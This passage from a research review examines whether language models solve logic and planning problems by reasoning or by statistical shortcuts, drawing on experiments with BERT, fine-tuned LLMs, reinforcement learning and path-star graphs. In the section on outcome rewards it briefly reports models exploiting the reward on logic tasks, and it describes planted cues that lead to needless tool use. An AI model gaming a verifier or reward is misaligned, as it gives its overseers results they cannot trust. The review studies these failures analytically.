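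The results fit partial reasoning better than no reasoning. The RP-trained copy scored 99.3% on LP at depth 2. As the puzzle about Alice showed, counts alone can't settle problems of this depth, so they are unlikely to produce such a score under a sampling method that wasn't used in training. A more elaborate feature might, but a feature that gave the right answer 99% of the time under both methods would be hard to tell apart from two steps of inference. The preprint responds that BERT never reaches 100% even on familiar problems at low depths, but its table shows 100.0%, at least after rounding, for the LP-trained copy at depths 0 and 1. The conference version omits the remark.

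BERT may have learned to carry out a few steps of inference and to fall back on statistical features when a problem needs more. That would explain why the RP-trained copy lost so little on balanced RP at low depths and 7.2 points at depth 6. A rough calculation shows what this account requires. Suppose that a model works out a share *c* of the problems correctly and guesses the rest, with a share *g* of its guesses being right. Then

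accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*.

If guesses on LP are no better than a coin flip, *g* is 0.5, and an accuracy of 57.3% at depth 6 means that *c* is about 0.15. If the model also works out 15% of the RP problems at depth 6, it must guess right on about 95% of the others to reach 95.5%. Always answering "false" would be right on only 76% of the RP problems at that depth, so the features would have to be very informative. Zhang and colleagues did not report how accurate a predictor could be using only such features.

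The other possibility is that *c* is much higher on RP than on LP, in which case BERT learned a form of inference that works better on some arrangements of rules than on others. RP sampling can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but a training set contains only a tiny fraction of them and may include very few of the layered arrangements typical of LP. A procedure that fails on those arrangements would be incorrect, but the failure would have little to do with features that predict the answer.

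### T5 and larger pretrained models

The argument rests on few assumptions about the type of model, so Zhang and colleagues expected it to apply beyond BERT. In the conference version they report experiments with T5, another Google model, which produces its answers as text. T5 also scored almost perfectly on its training distribution and failed badly on others. It generalised better once they had removed the number of rules as a feature. They describe these results in words and refer to an appendix for details.

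Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, ran a similar test on newer and much larger models. They fine-tuned eight models with roughly 3 to 8 billion internal numbers, compared with about 110 million in BERT-base. The 100,000 training problems came from a different sampling method, which draws random statements and discards any that contradict the earlier ones. The researchers then tested the models on new problems of this kind and on simplified RP and LP problems, in which every rule has a single condition. No problem needed more than three inferences, and half the answers at each depth were true, so guessing gives 50%. At depth 3, the models scored as follows:

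| Model | Familiar problems | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.4 | 93.2 | 85.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 94.4 | 90.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.4 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

Most of the fine-tuned models did considerably worse on RP and LP. Ariyani and colleagues write that all of them did, but Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B lost at most 1.2 points, which means little when each score comes from only about 250 problems. The failure that Zhang and colleagues found can therefore occur in models dozens of times larger than BERT, but it is not inevitable, at least for problems this simple.

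The researchers also looked for the cause. In their training data, facts appeared among the rules, whereas in RP and LP all the facts came at the end. Some LP problems also contained repeated statements. When the researchers added up to ten repetitions to the test problems, Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate on both RP and LP. Moving the facts to the beginning reduced its accuracy on RP by up to 14 points. Neither change affects what follows from the statements, so the model's method is not purely logical. These results are evidence that the model is sensitive to how problems are presented, but they do not establish that it uses a statistical feature, because the experiments do not show that repetition or the position of the facts predicted the right answer in training.

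Ariyani and colleagues also tested OpenAI models without fine-tuning them. GPT-4o scored 51.2% on LP at depth 3 when it answered directly and 65.6% when prompted for a chain of thought. The reasoning model o3-mini scored between 98.4% and 99.6% on RP and LP at that depth, depending on the prompt.

Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, tested models on problems of depth up to 11 modelled on SimpleLogic. Half of the 7,200 test problems used ordinary adjectives and half used strings of random characters. BERT, fine-tuned on 40,000 problems of depth 0 to 7, scored 71% on the ordinary words and 61% on the random strings. They also tested two reasoning models without fine-tuning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% and 65%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved every problem in both sets, so GPT-5 had no failures on these problems for statistical features to explain. Roy and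 colleagues did not compare RP with LP, so they did not test whether a change in the correlations hurts these models.

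## Training that removes the features or teaches the steps

If statistical features cause the failures, removing those features from the training data or supervising each inference should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues removed only one feature, the number of rules, and this recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that BERT was missing on LP at depth 6. Later researchers weakened many features at once, taught models the individual steps of a proof, or used reinforcement learning.

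### Whole proofs and single steps

In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson repeated the BERT experiments and also added proofs to the SimpleLogic problems. They used these proofs to train two versions of BART, a text-generating model about the same size as BERT. The whole-proof version writes an entire proof as one text ending in "true" or "false". The single-step version only chooses the next rule to apply. An ordinary program then applies that rule, adds its conclusion to the facts, and returns the updated problem to the model. If the rule's conditions don't hold, the program returns the problem unchanged. The loop ends when the model answers "true" or "false".

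The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all depths, with the training problems named first in each heading.

| Model | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only | 98.5 | 84.7 | 98.6 | 75.0 |
| BART, whole proofs | 84.5 | 75.2 | 93.9 | 80.6 |
| BART, single steps with a program | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 99.87 |

Training on whole proofs helped little. The RP-trained version did worse than BERT even on RP, so it had not learned the task well. On LP, it called about 43% of the false queries true, but only 6% of the true queries false. After training on balanced RP, where the number of rules no longer predicts the answer, the first figure fell to 27%. Enström and colleagues conclude that the whole-proof model was still using the number of rules. That is plausible, but balancing also raised its accuracy on RP from 84.5% to 88.7%, so some of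 the improvement may just come from better learning.

The single-step version was almost perfect whatever it was trained on. One reason is that the model only has to choose the next step. To do that, it must find a rule whose conditions are all among the facts, and the number of rules doesn't help it do so. The program keeps track of what has been proved and does the chaining, the part of the task where BERT's accuracy had fallen as depth increased. The result shows that a transformer can learn single inferences that carry over from one sampling method to another, but not that it could chain them without help. Splitting the proofs into steps also produced nearly four million training examples, and Enström and colleagues acknowledge that the extra data probably contributed to the high accuracy.

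Fewer than 1% of the single-step proofs contained an error, and many of these errors came from BART's earlier training on ordinary text. For example, the model wrote "courageous" where a rule had "fearless", and it treated the query "gorgeous" as proved because "glamorous" was a fact.

### Three changes to the training

Vompa and Tammet left out the helper program, so their models had to do all the chaining themselves. They trained small transformers from scratch on RP problems with up to 30 atoms and a depth of up to 6, then tested them on LP. Depth is the number of rounds of forward chaining it takes to prove the query or run out of new conclusions. Most of the models had 8 layers and about two million weights. Half the answers at each depth were true, so guessing scores 50%. Vompa and Tammet changed the usual training in three ways.

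They first paired every training problem with a near-copy that had the opposite answer. To make a true query false, a program removed rules or facts until the query could no longer be proved, usually replacing each with another that didn't restore the proof. To make a false query true, it added one rule that completed a proof and deleted another rule whose conclusion was the query. The two versions of the puzzle about Alice are such a pair.

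A short calculation shows why such pairs should discourage shortcuts. Suppose a classifier scores each problem by a weighted sum of its surface features, with weights *w*. The features of the two problems in a pair differ by Δφ, and the classifier needs their scores to differ by at least ε. Its weights must then satisfy

‖*w*‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Halving the difference between the two problems doubles the size of the weights needed, and standard training methods penalise large weights. The argument covers only weighted sums, though, and a transformer can combine features in more complicated ways.

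The pairs nearly eliminated the correlation between the number of rules and a true answer because the correlations among the original problems (0.277) and the copies (−0.247) nearly cancel out. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model able to tell copies from originals could still apply a different rule of thumb to each. Some features also kept part of their predictive value. The correlation for the number of rules that conclude with the query fell from 0.486 to 0.131.

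Vompa and Tammet next let every token in the problem statement draw on every other. In most current language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model can't use a fact near the end of a problem when it processes a rule near the start.

Finally, they trained the model on two outputs for each problem, a direct answer and a chain of thought that lists the steps of forward chaining. The model produced each output without access to the other, so training on the steps could improve its direct answers only through the weights that both outputs share.

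### What each change contributed

Vompa and Tammet trained models with every combination of these changes, both with and without the feed-forward layers that transformers normally contain. The feed-forward layers made no consistent difference. The table shows how many percentage points each change added, on average, to the accuracy of direct answers.

| Change | Effect on RP | Effect on LP |
|---|---|---|
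| Joint training on answers and chains of thought | +19.6 | +18.9 |
| Full visibility of the problem | +7.7 | +8.4 |
| Matched pairs, with joint training | −0.5 | +7.1 |
| Matched pairs, without joint training | −27.5 | −0.6 |

The accuracies of some individual models, all without feed-forward layers, make the pattern easier to see:

| Training on RP | Accuracy on RP | Accuracy on LP |
|---|---|---|
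| Direct answers only | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| With matched pairs | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| With joint training | 92.6 | 66.3 |
| With joint training and matched pairs | 93.0 | 77.7 |
| With joint training and full visibility | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| With all three | 98.4 | 85.7 |

Matched pairs alone lowered accuracy on RP almost to the level of guessing and barely changed it on LP. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that reduces its training error only through spurious correlations has nothing left to learn from once they are gone. This drop is fairly good evidence that ordinary training on RP depends on such features, at least in its early stages. But the pairs also make training less reliable. With matched pairs and full visibility, one model reached 83.3% on RP, while the same model with feed-forward layers reached 53.6%. Some of these models may have failed to start learning, which is little evidence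 of how a successfully trained model finds its answers. Either way, weakening the features did not by itself lead the network to the correct method.

Combined with joint training, the pairs helped on LP but not on RP, as one would expect if the pairs had removed a shortcut that works on RP and fails elsewhere. The pairs also double the amount of training data, so Vompa and Tammet compared models trained on equal amounts of data, all with both of the other changes. Average accuracy on LP over three runs was 76.9% without pairs and 85.1% with them. The extra data therefore does not explain the gain, although the runs without pairs varied a good deal.

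The largest gain came from joint training, which doesn't change the features. The number of rules predicts the answer exactly as well as before, yet the model does much better on LP. This is hard to explain if the presence of predictive features is enough to cause the failure. It makes more sense if whether a model learns a shortcut or the correct method depends on how easy each is to learn. Practice at writing out the steps makes the correct method easier to learn, and training on matched pairs makes the shortcut less useful.

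### Deeper problems and written steps

With all three changes in place, Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers. These are the accuracies on LP, still after training only on RP:

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Chain of thought, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Chain of thought, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 24 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
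| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

At the reasoning depths used in training, a model with 24 layers shows almost none of the gap between RP and LP that Zhang and colleagues found in BERT. The extra layers helped only when combined with joint training. Without it, models with 16 and 32 layers scored 53.9% and 61.6% on LP, both below the 8-layer model's 65.6%.

Beyond depth 6, the chain of thought kept its advantage except on RP problems with up to 60 atoms, where the 128-layer model scored 88.9% answering directly and 81.0% with a chain of thought. The advantage probably arises because a fixed number of layers can compute only so much in one pass, and each written step gives the model another pass. This can't be the full explanation, because if each layer performed one round of inference, far fewer than 128 would be enough for depth 12. Vompa and Tammet leave open why so many layers were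 needed, and suggest that the models may mix several methods.

Their models are also artificial in that the input marks each token as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion, which ordinary text does not do. The researchers also say matched pairs are generally difficult to construct. They tested some general-purpose models with about 30 billion weights, without further training. When these models answered directly, their accuracy on LP fell to about 50% from depth 2 onwards. Alibaba's Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both RP and LP when it wrote out its steps.

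### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning has considerably improved the written reasoning of models like Qwen 3, but it commonly rewards only the final answer. A shortcut that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning, so this training may not remove shortcuts.

Vompa and Tammet trained their own models further on RP with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training produced no meaningful improvement on other distributions, even when they added small rewards for valid steps.

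Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, studied the question on theory-of-mind problems, which ask what the characters in a story believe, want or intend. They first checked eight datasets for shortcuts. A language model proposed simple rules for guessing the answers, and the researchers ran each rule as a small program on held-out questions. Four datasets had serious shortcuts. In one of them, ExploreToM, three rules correctly answered 91% of the questions. One of these rules was to name the container mentioned last.

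The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM or on OpenToM, a dataset in which they had found no such shortcut. Supervised training used the correct answers without reasoning text. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | ExploreToM → ExploreToM | ExploreToM → Hi-ToM | OpenToM → OpenToM | OpenToM → ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 67.5 |
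| Supervised | 95.8 | 34.2 | 83.1 | 56.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 70.4 |

Models trained on ExploreToM with either supervised training or reinforcement learning scored very well on familiar questions but worse than the untrained model on Hi-ToM, another set of stories. After training on OpenToM, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the unfamiliar ToMATO dataset, while supervised training reduced it. Zhong and colleagues also changed a few words in the OpenToM stories to reverse the right answer, such as "like" to "dislike". These changes lowered accuracy by 17 points for the supervised model and by 8 for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

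Hi-ToM is a poor test of reasoning because it also has a strong shortcut, so the drop on it mainly shows that what the models learned from ExploreToM did not transfer. The advantage of reinforcement learning on OpenToM also depended on the models writing out their reasoning. When the researchers rewarded direct answers instead, accuracy there was 78.7%, lower than with supervised training. They also call a dataset clean if their search found no shortcut, though they admit the search could miss some. Even so, the same reward had opposite effects on transfer depending on the training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a theoretical result that also holds only with the right training data.

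In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers deliberately planted a shortcut in the training data. They used 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems to train a Qwen2.5 model that could search the web or run Python code, and they rewarded correct final answers. Every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web-index label. The researchers then added the tag to mathematics problems, where searching is useless. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the tag raised the model's search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so the unnecessary searches could easily have gone unnoticed in a test of accuracy alone. Another cue, an instruction about answer format, increased searches less but reduced accuracy by 11.8 points.

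The shortcut did not always form. Tags suggesting code, placed on the mathematics problems, caused little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The model had improved greatly at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues propose that it links a cue to a tool only once it can use the tool reliably. The shortcut also weakened as the correlation between cue and question type weakened. With the answer-format cue, searches on a harder mathematics set rose by 21.7 points when all the training examples with the cue were factual questions, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. These figures come from one model, 30 training steps and a single run per condition, so the apparent threshold may well differ in other settings.

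*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a different kind of shortcut. On logic tasks, GPT-5 and other models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers sometimes exploited the reward, while the tested models without that training never did.

### The argument that outcome rewards favour shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, try to derive the problem mathematically. Let *S* be a shortcut feature, *C* the underlying structure and *R* the reward for a right answer. The argument makes two main assumptions. On the training data, once *S* is known, *C* provides no further information about *R*. And *S* is much easier to learn than *C*, meaning that a network starting from random weights needs far fewer examples. It follows that a model can earn nearly the full reward with an internal representation *Z* that contains nothing about *C* beyond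 what *S* already provides, or

*I*(*Z*; *C* | *S*) = 0,

where *I* measures shared information. Chen and colleagues infer that training will tend towards this solution because it is easier to reach.

They also argue that more data of the same kind won't help. Let η be the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with the structure, and δ the smallest average loss on the others. The loss on new problems is at least (1 − η)δ, however many training examples there are. If the shortcut works for 80% of the types and the loss on the rest is at least 0.5, the overall loss can't fall below 0.1. The compression account of Marty and colleagues leads to the same conclusion in this special case, because a shortcut that is just as accurate on the training data never comes to need a longer description than the structure does.

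The first assumption is very strong. The number of rules in SimpleLogic falls far short of it, since for some numbers of rules about half the answers are true, and only the structure determines which. The three rules for ExploreToM come closer, but a model would still gain by reasoning on the remaining 9% of questions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the tag predicted the right tool perfectly, and the effect of their other cue disappeared when the correlation weakened. A training set that mixes many kinds of problems is less likely to contain one simple feature that predicts every answer, though it may contain many that each predict the answers to some of the problems.

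The assumption about ease of learning doesn't fit reinforcement learning well either. This training usually starts from a model that has already learned from a lot of text and may be able to make some inferences. For such a model, reasoning correctly might be easier than discovering a new shortcut. Chen and colleagues accept that the effect may weaken when the correct method is relatively simple. Even if both assumptions hold, the mathematics shows only that a shortcut solution exists. The claim that training will lead to that solution depends on the assumed preference for easy features.

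Chen and colleagues propose rewarding each intermediate step, because a shortcut that supplies only the final answer can't produce a valid derivation. They compared step rewards with final-answer rewards on 472 mathematics problems, first in their normal form and then with an altered rule, such as doing addition before multiplication.

| Model | Reward | Normal rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
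| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Step rewards made a large difference under the altered rules but little difference under the normal rules. But the "shortcut" here is the usual order of operations, which is the correct method in ordinary mathematics and not a statistical feature. The comparison also omits the models' scores before this training, so the final-answer reward may have preserved an existing habit rather than created it.

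Yang and colleagues obtained a similar benefit in their tool experiment. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the trained model's reward by half a point. The increase in searches caused by the cues fell to at most 0.3 points, with no general loss of accuracy. Such training needs a reliable judge of individual steps, which Chen and colleagues say is expensive and difficult to build where the correct steps are unclear. This is easier in formal logic, where a program can check each inference. *VeriLogic* (2026) uses such checks to reward intermediate judgments and proofs as well as the final decision.

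## Training experiments on planning problems

A model trained to write plans by next-token prediction learns to predict each action from the problem and the correct actions before it. The regularities that help it do this may link the problem to an action, much as the number of rules in a logic problem is linked to the answer "true". They may also link one action to the next, or a position in the plan to the action that usually appears there. Two small experiments, one on a sliding puzzle and one on graphs, show how a model can learn such regularities well and still fail to plan.

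### A puzzle solver that fails on easy boards

In the 15-puzzle, 15 numbered tiles sit on a four-by-four grid with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a GPT, the type of transformer behind ChatGPT, from scratch to solve it. The training texts contained no human language. Each one described a board in 16 tokens, then listed the tiles to move, in sequence, and ended with a full stop. An ordinary program produced these texts by solving a million random boards.

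The trained model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 of them, it made exactly the moves the program would have made, and it solved two of the other four by a different route. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that was stuck. It also lost on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

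The reason is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Most take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. There is therefore about a 70% chance that the model's million random training boards included none this easy. The model's accuracy was close to perfect at the difficulty levels common in training and fell steeply on easier boards.

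This explanation needs a qualification, because every solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had trained on the right last move a million times. But it had almost certainly never seen such a board written out at the start. A method that worked out the current board and chose a move from it would handle both cases, so the model must be doing something else, at least in part. It may be using the number of moves made so far, since a full stop never came straight after the board in training. Or it may keep track of the tiles in a way that fails when they start out nearly in order. Bhatia's tests do not separate these possibilities, and they cover only one model and one program's way of solving the puzzle.

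### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple problem that requires looking ahead. A path-star graph has a start node with *D* arms of equal length leading away from it. The model receives the start, the goal, which is the end of one arm, and a list of all the edges, the links between neighbouring nodes. It must write the path from start to goal. Suppose there are five arms, the start is 7 and the goal is 2:

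- 7 → 31 → 4 → 18 → 52
- 7 → 12 → 60 → 9 → 2
- 7 → 45 → 23 → 77 → 36
- 7 → 88 → 15 → 50 → 64
- 7 → 3 → 91 → 28 → 70

The model gets the 20 edges in random order, not grouped by arm as they are here, and the right answer is 7, 12, 60, 9, 2. Only one edge leads to 2, and it comes from 9. Only one leads to 9, and it comes from 60. Tracing the path back to the start and then reversing it solves the problem without any search.

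Next-token training adjusts the model to maximise

Σ log *P*(*r*ᵢ | *p*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the problem and the *r*s are the nodes of the correct path. The correct earlier nodes are part of the input, a practice called teacher forcing. When the model has to predict 60, it has already received 12, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 12. The same lookup yields 9 and then 2. It doesn't yield 12, because five edges begin with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

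Once the model has learned the lookup, it can learn to trace the path back only from predicting the first node, and it gets no credit there for a partly correct trace. Getting from 2 back to 12 takes three steps. If the model could try any of ten operations at each step, only one combination in 1,000 would be right, and the others would give no sign that it was getting closer. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the time needed to learn such a chain grows exponentially with the number of steps.

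A model that picks an arm at random and then follows the edges solves 1/*D* of the problems, or 20% with five arms. When given the correct earlier nodes, the same model would correctly predict (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 80% of the nodes after the start, on average. The model can therefore appear to have mostly met the training objective while failing four in five problems.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, one of them pretrained on text, and Mamba, a network of a different design. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape until it fitted them perfectly, but it still solved only about 1/*D* of new graphs of that shape. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed its arm to the end, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

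Following an edge from the correct node is a valid step, unlike guessing "true" because a problem has many rules. But the lookup uses up most of the training signal, so the model never learns the one choice that matters. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the lookup would remain available even with unlimited data of the same kind.

### Changes to training that solve the task

The models learned the task much better when they wrote the path backwards, from goal to start, and even models trained from scratch could then solve it. In that order, each node follows from a single edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with a meaningless token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but it worked on some of the easier graphs. On those graphs, one model learned the nodes nearest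 the goal first, as it would if it were tracing the path back.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the conclusion that next-token training is unsuited to planning. Small transformers failed on the standard task in every run, even on graphs with nine nodes and up to 100 million fresh examples. But several modest changes made it learnable:

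- hiding some of the earlier nodes, or replacing them with random ones
- training the model to predict later nodes as well as the next one
- training on certain branching trees, then testing on path-star graphs
- asking for the path to any node on the arm, not only its end
- mixing arms of different lengths in the training data

The last two changes leave the single-edge lookup fully available, so the lookup can't be the only reason for the failure. Frydenlund argues that all five changes break the task into smaller ones. If the goal is sometimes only two edges from the start, the model can learn to trace back one edge, then two, and so on. This restores the partial credit that the original task lacks. The changes worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous, and none solved the task on large graphs.

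Another of Frydenlund's experiments raises doubts about whether the task measures planning at all. The models first had to write a list pairing the first node of each arm with its last node. They learned to identify both sets of nodes but usually could not match them, even when one node of a pair was already in the list and they only had to follow the edges to the other. The models learned the task in only four of 80 runs. They had more difficulty following a chain of edges internally than choosing between arms.

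The 2025 paper *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* still treats the original task as a clear failure of the training objective, calling it "a minimal textbook adversarial example to next-token learning". This is compatible with Frydenlund's results. Ordinary training fails on the task as Bachmann and Nagarajan built it, but the failure depends on details that more varied problems may not share.

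Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the role of the lookup further in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. They first trained models on graphs with two arms. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Models trained to predict one additional token reached 100% with 500,000 examples, although they still wrote one node at a time at test time. The researchers then used binary trees, in which every node along the path branches, so no single edge reveals the next node. Next-token training improved with more data on these trees, as one would expect if the lookup had been blocking it. Multi-token training remained better in most settings, so it must do more than remove the lookup. In a simplified two-layer model, the researchers proved that multi-token training leads the first layer to find the goal and the second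 to trace back from it.

The benefit varied greatly between tasks. In 3-SAT, where the model must find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. In Countdown, which asks for a way to combine given numbers into a target, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a different method, which trains the model to predict its own next internal state. Unlike the multi-token methods in the comparison, this method solved close to 100% of the path-star problems for every graph shape tested.

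Researchers can also keep next-token training but change what the model writes. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. They proved that two-layer transformers trained on suitable records of such searches learn the procedure and can apply it to unseen graphs. The records include wrong turns, so the model doesn't have to know the right branch before it writes the first step.

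### Rare problems, leaked clues and correlated features

The puzzle and the graph task fail for different reasons, and neither reason is quite the one that Zhang and colleagues proposed for logic problems. Each suggests a different change to the training:

| Cause | Example | Does it cause failure on familiar problems? | Change that would test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some types of problem are very rare in training | Nearly solved 15-puzzle boards | No | Add problems of the rare type |
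| The training method leaks clues to the answer | Correct earlier nodes in the path-star task | Yes | Hide or alter the supplied part of the answer |
| A feature of the problem correlates with the answer | Number of rules in SimpleLogic | Seldom | Resample so that the correlation disappears |

The causes can overlap. Nearly solved boards are so rare that an early position in the sequence predicts almost perfectly that the puzzle isn't finished, so rarity has produced a correlated feature. BERT had a fair number of exceptions to the correlation to learn from in SimpleLogic, whereas Bhatia's model had practically none.

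In the path-star task, no comparable feature indicates the right arm, because the node numbers, the order of the edges and the choice of arm are all random. Models' failure on this task is evidence that next-token training can discourage looking ahead, but it does not support the claim that models fail at planning because planning problems carry statistical features.

### Fine-tuning on plans

In an early case from 2023, a fine-tuned GPT-3 solved 122 of 600 Blocksworld problems, and any of the three causes could explain its failures. Valmeekam and colleagues kept a fifth of their 1,000 example problems for validation, leaving about 800 for training. In the earlier version of the experiment, they also asked for the best plan, and the model found an optimal one for 110 of 500 problems, more than the 82 it solved when asked for any plan. Every optimal plan is also valid, so the lower figure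 probably reflects how the request was worded as well as the model's ability to plan.

A more recent experiment suggests that the small training set mattered. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3 on plans from ten domains, using 80% of their 4,000 problems per domain for training. The model produced valid plans for 90% of new Blocksworld problems and 82.9% of new problems across all ten domains. The test problems differed from those in the GPT-3 experiment, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

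The same model solved none of 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains that were not in its training data. Its plans were written correctly and seldom violated an action's preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned something about which actions are possible that carried over to new domains, but not how to choose between them.

Belcamino and colleagues also trained three variants of the model. The first used arbitrary names for actions, predicates and objects, which changed from problem to problem. The second left out each plan's step numbers, brackets and end marker. The third had one round of training on this compact format, followed by reinforcement learning in which a plan-checking program supplied the reward. The table shows the percentage of valid plans in some of the domains.

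| Domain | Standard format | Arbitrary names | Compact format | Compact format with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues take the lower average scores for arbitrary names and the compact format as a sign that the model depends on the surface of the text. But they trained and tested each variant in the same format, so the scores show that some formats are harder to learn from, not that a model trained on ordinary names relies on them. The scores also come from single runs with 100 test problems per domain, and training was unstable. In the standard format, the Blocksworld score was 96% after one pass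 through the data, 50% after two and 90% after three.

The easiest explanation for the zero on new domains is that the model trained on too few. The researchers themselves say that ten domains may not be enough for a model to learn anything general about reaching goals. Leaked clues could also have contributed, because a model that always receives the correct earlier actions during training can learn which action tends to come next without learning why it helps. Such a model would write legal but aimless plans, similar to those Belcamino and colleagues saw. Reinforcement learning removes this help, since the model has to continue from its own actions. The model still scored zero, but it had already trained in the usual way, and reinforcement learning used the same ten domains. The experiment didn't identify or balance any feature that predicts the right actions, so it can't show how much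 correlated features contributed.

Changing the prediction target makes much less difference in Blocksworld than in the path-star task. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that, with the largest training set, ordinary training reached 77.9% accuracy, a basic two-token method 79.3%, and the best of the more elaborate versions 85.7%. With the smallest training set, ordinary training reached 45.6% and the same elaborate version 52.8%. Adding training examples raised accuracy far more than predicting further ahead did, so leaked clues are unlikely to be the main obstacle in Blocksworld.

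Training on the reasoning behind a plan can produce larger gains. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes models to write out logical reasoning about their plans and gives them feedback from a plan checker. For one model, this raised the share of valid plans by an average of 35 percentage points over ordinary instruction tuning, with large differences between the three test domains. GPT-4 reached 91%, 59% and 78% in those domains. Detailed feedback on what was wrong with a plan consistently worked better than feedback that only said whether the plan was valid.

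## Tests with reworded problems and with problems no one had solved

Zhang and colleagues could resample BERT's training data, but researchers outside the AI companies can't do this for a commercial model, and they rarely know what its training data contained. They can instead run a rewording test, in which they change a problem's wording, names or numbers, keep its underlying structure and difficulty the same, and see whether the model's accuracy changes. A model that works from the structure should do equally well on every version. Researchers have also reordered multiple-choice options and premises whose order doesn't matter, according to a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*.

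### What a drop in accuracy can show

If accuracy drops, the model's method probably depends on something that has no bearing on the answer. The drop does not reveal what that is, or whether it correlated with right answers in training, as the explanation requires. It can also have other causes:

- The new wording may be ambiguous, so that the model answers a different question.
- A longer number or an unusual name may split into more tokens, which makes it easier to miscopy or miscalculate.
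- Added text may make the relevant facts harder to find.
- The model may have memorised the original problem, in which case the first score was too high.

Memorising a problem is another way of ignoring its structure. It differs from using a statistical feature because a memorised answer helps with only one problem, while a feature such as the number of rules helps with thousands. Song and colleagues write that researchers attribute the drops to a general lack of robustness or to overfitting to public test sets.

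### The word "not"

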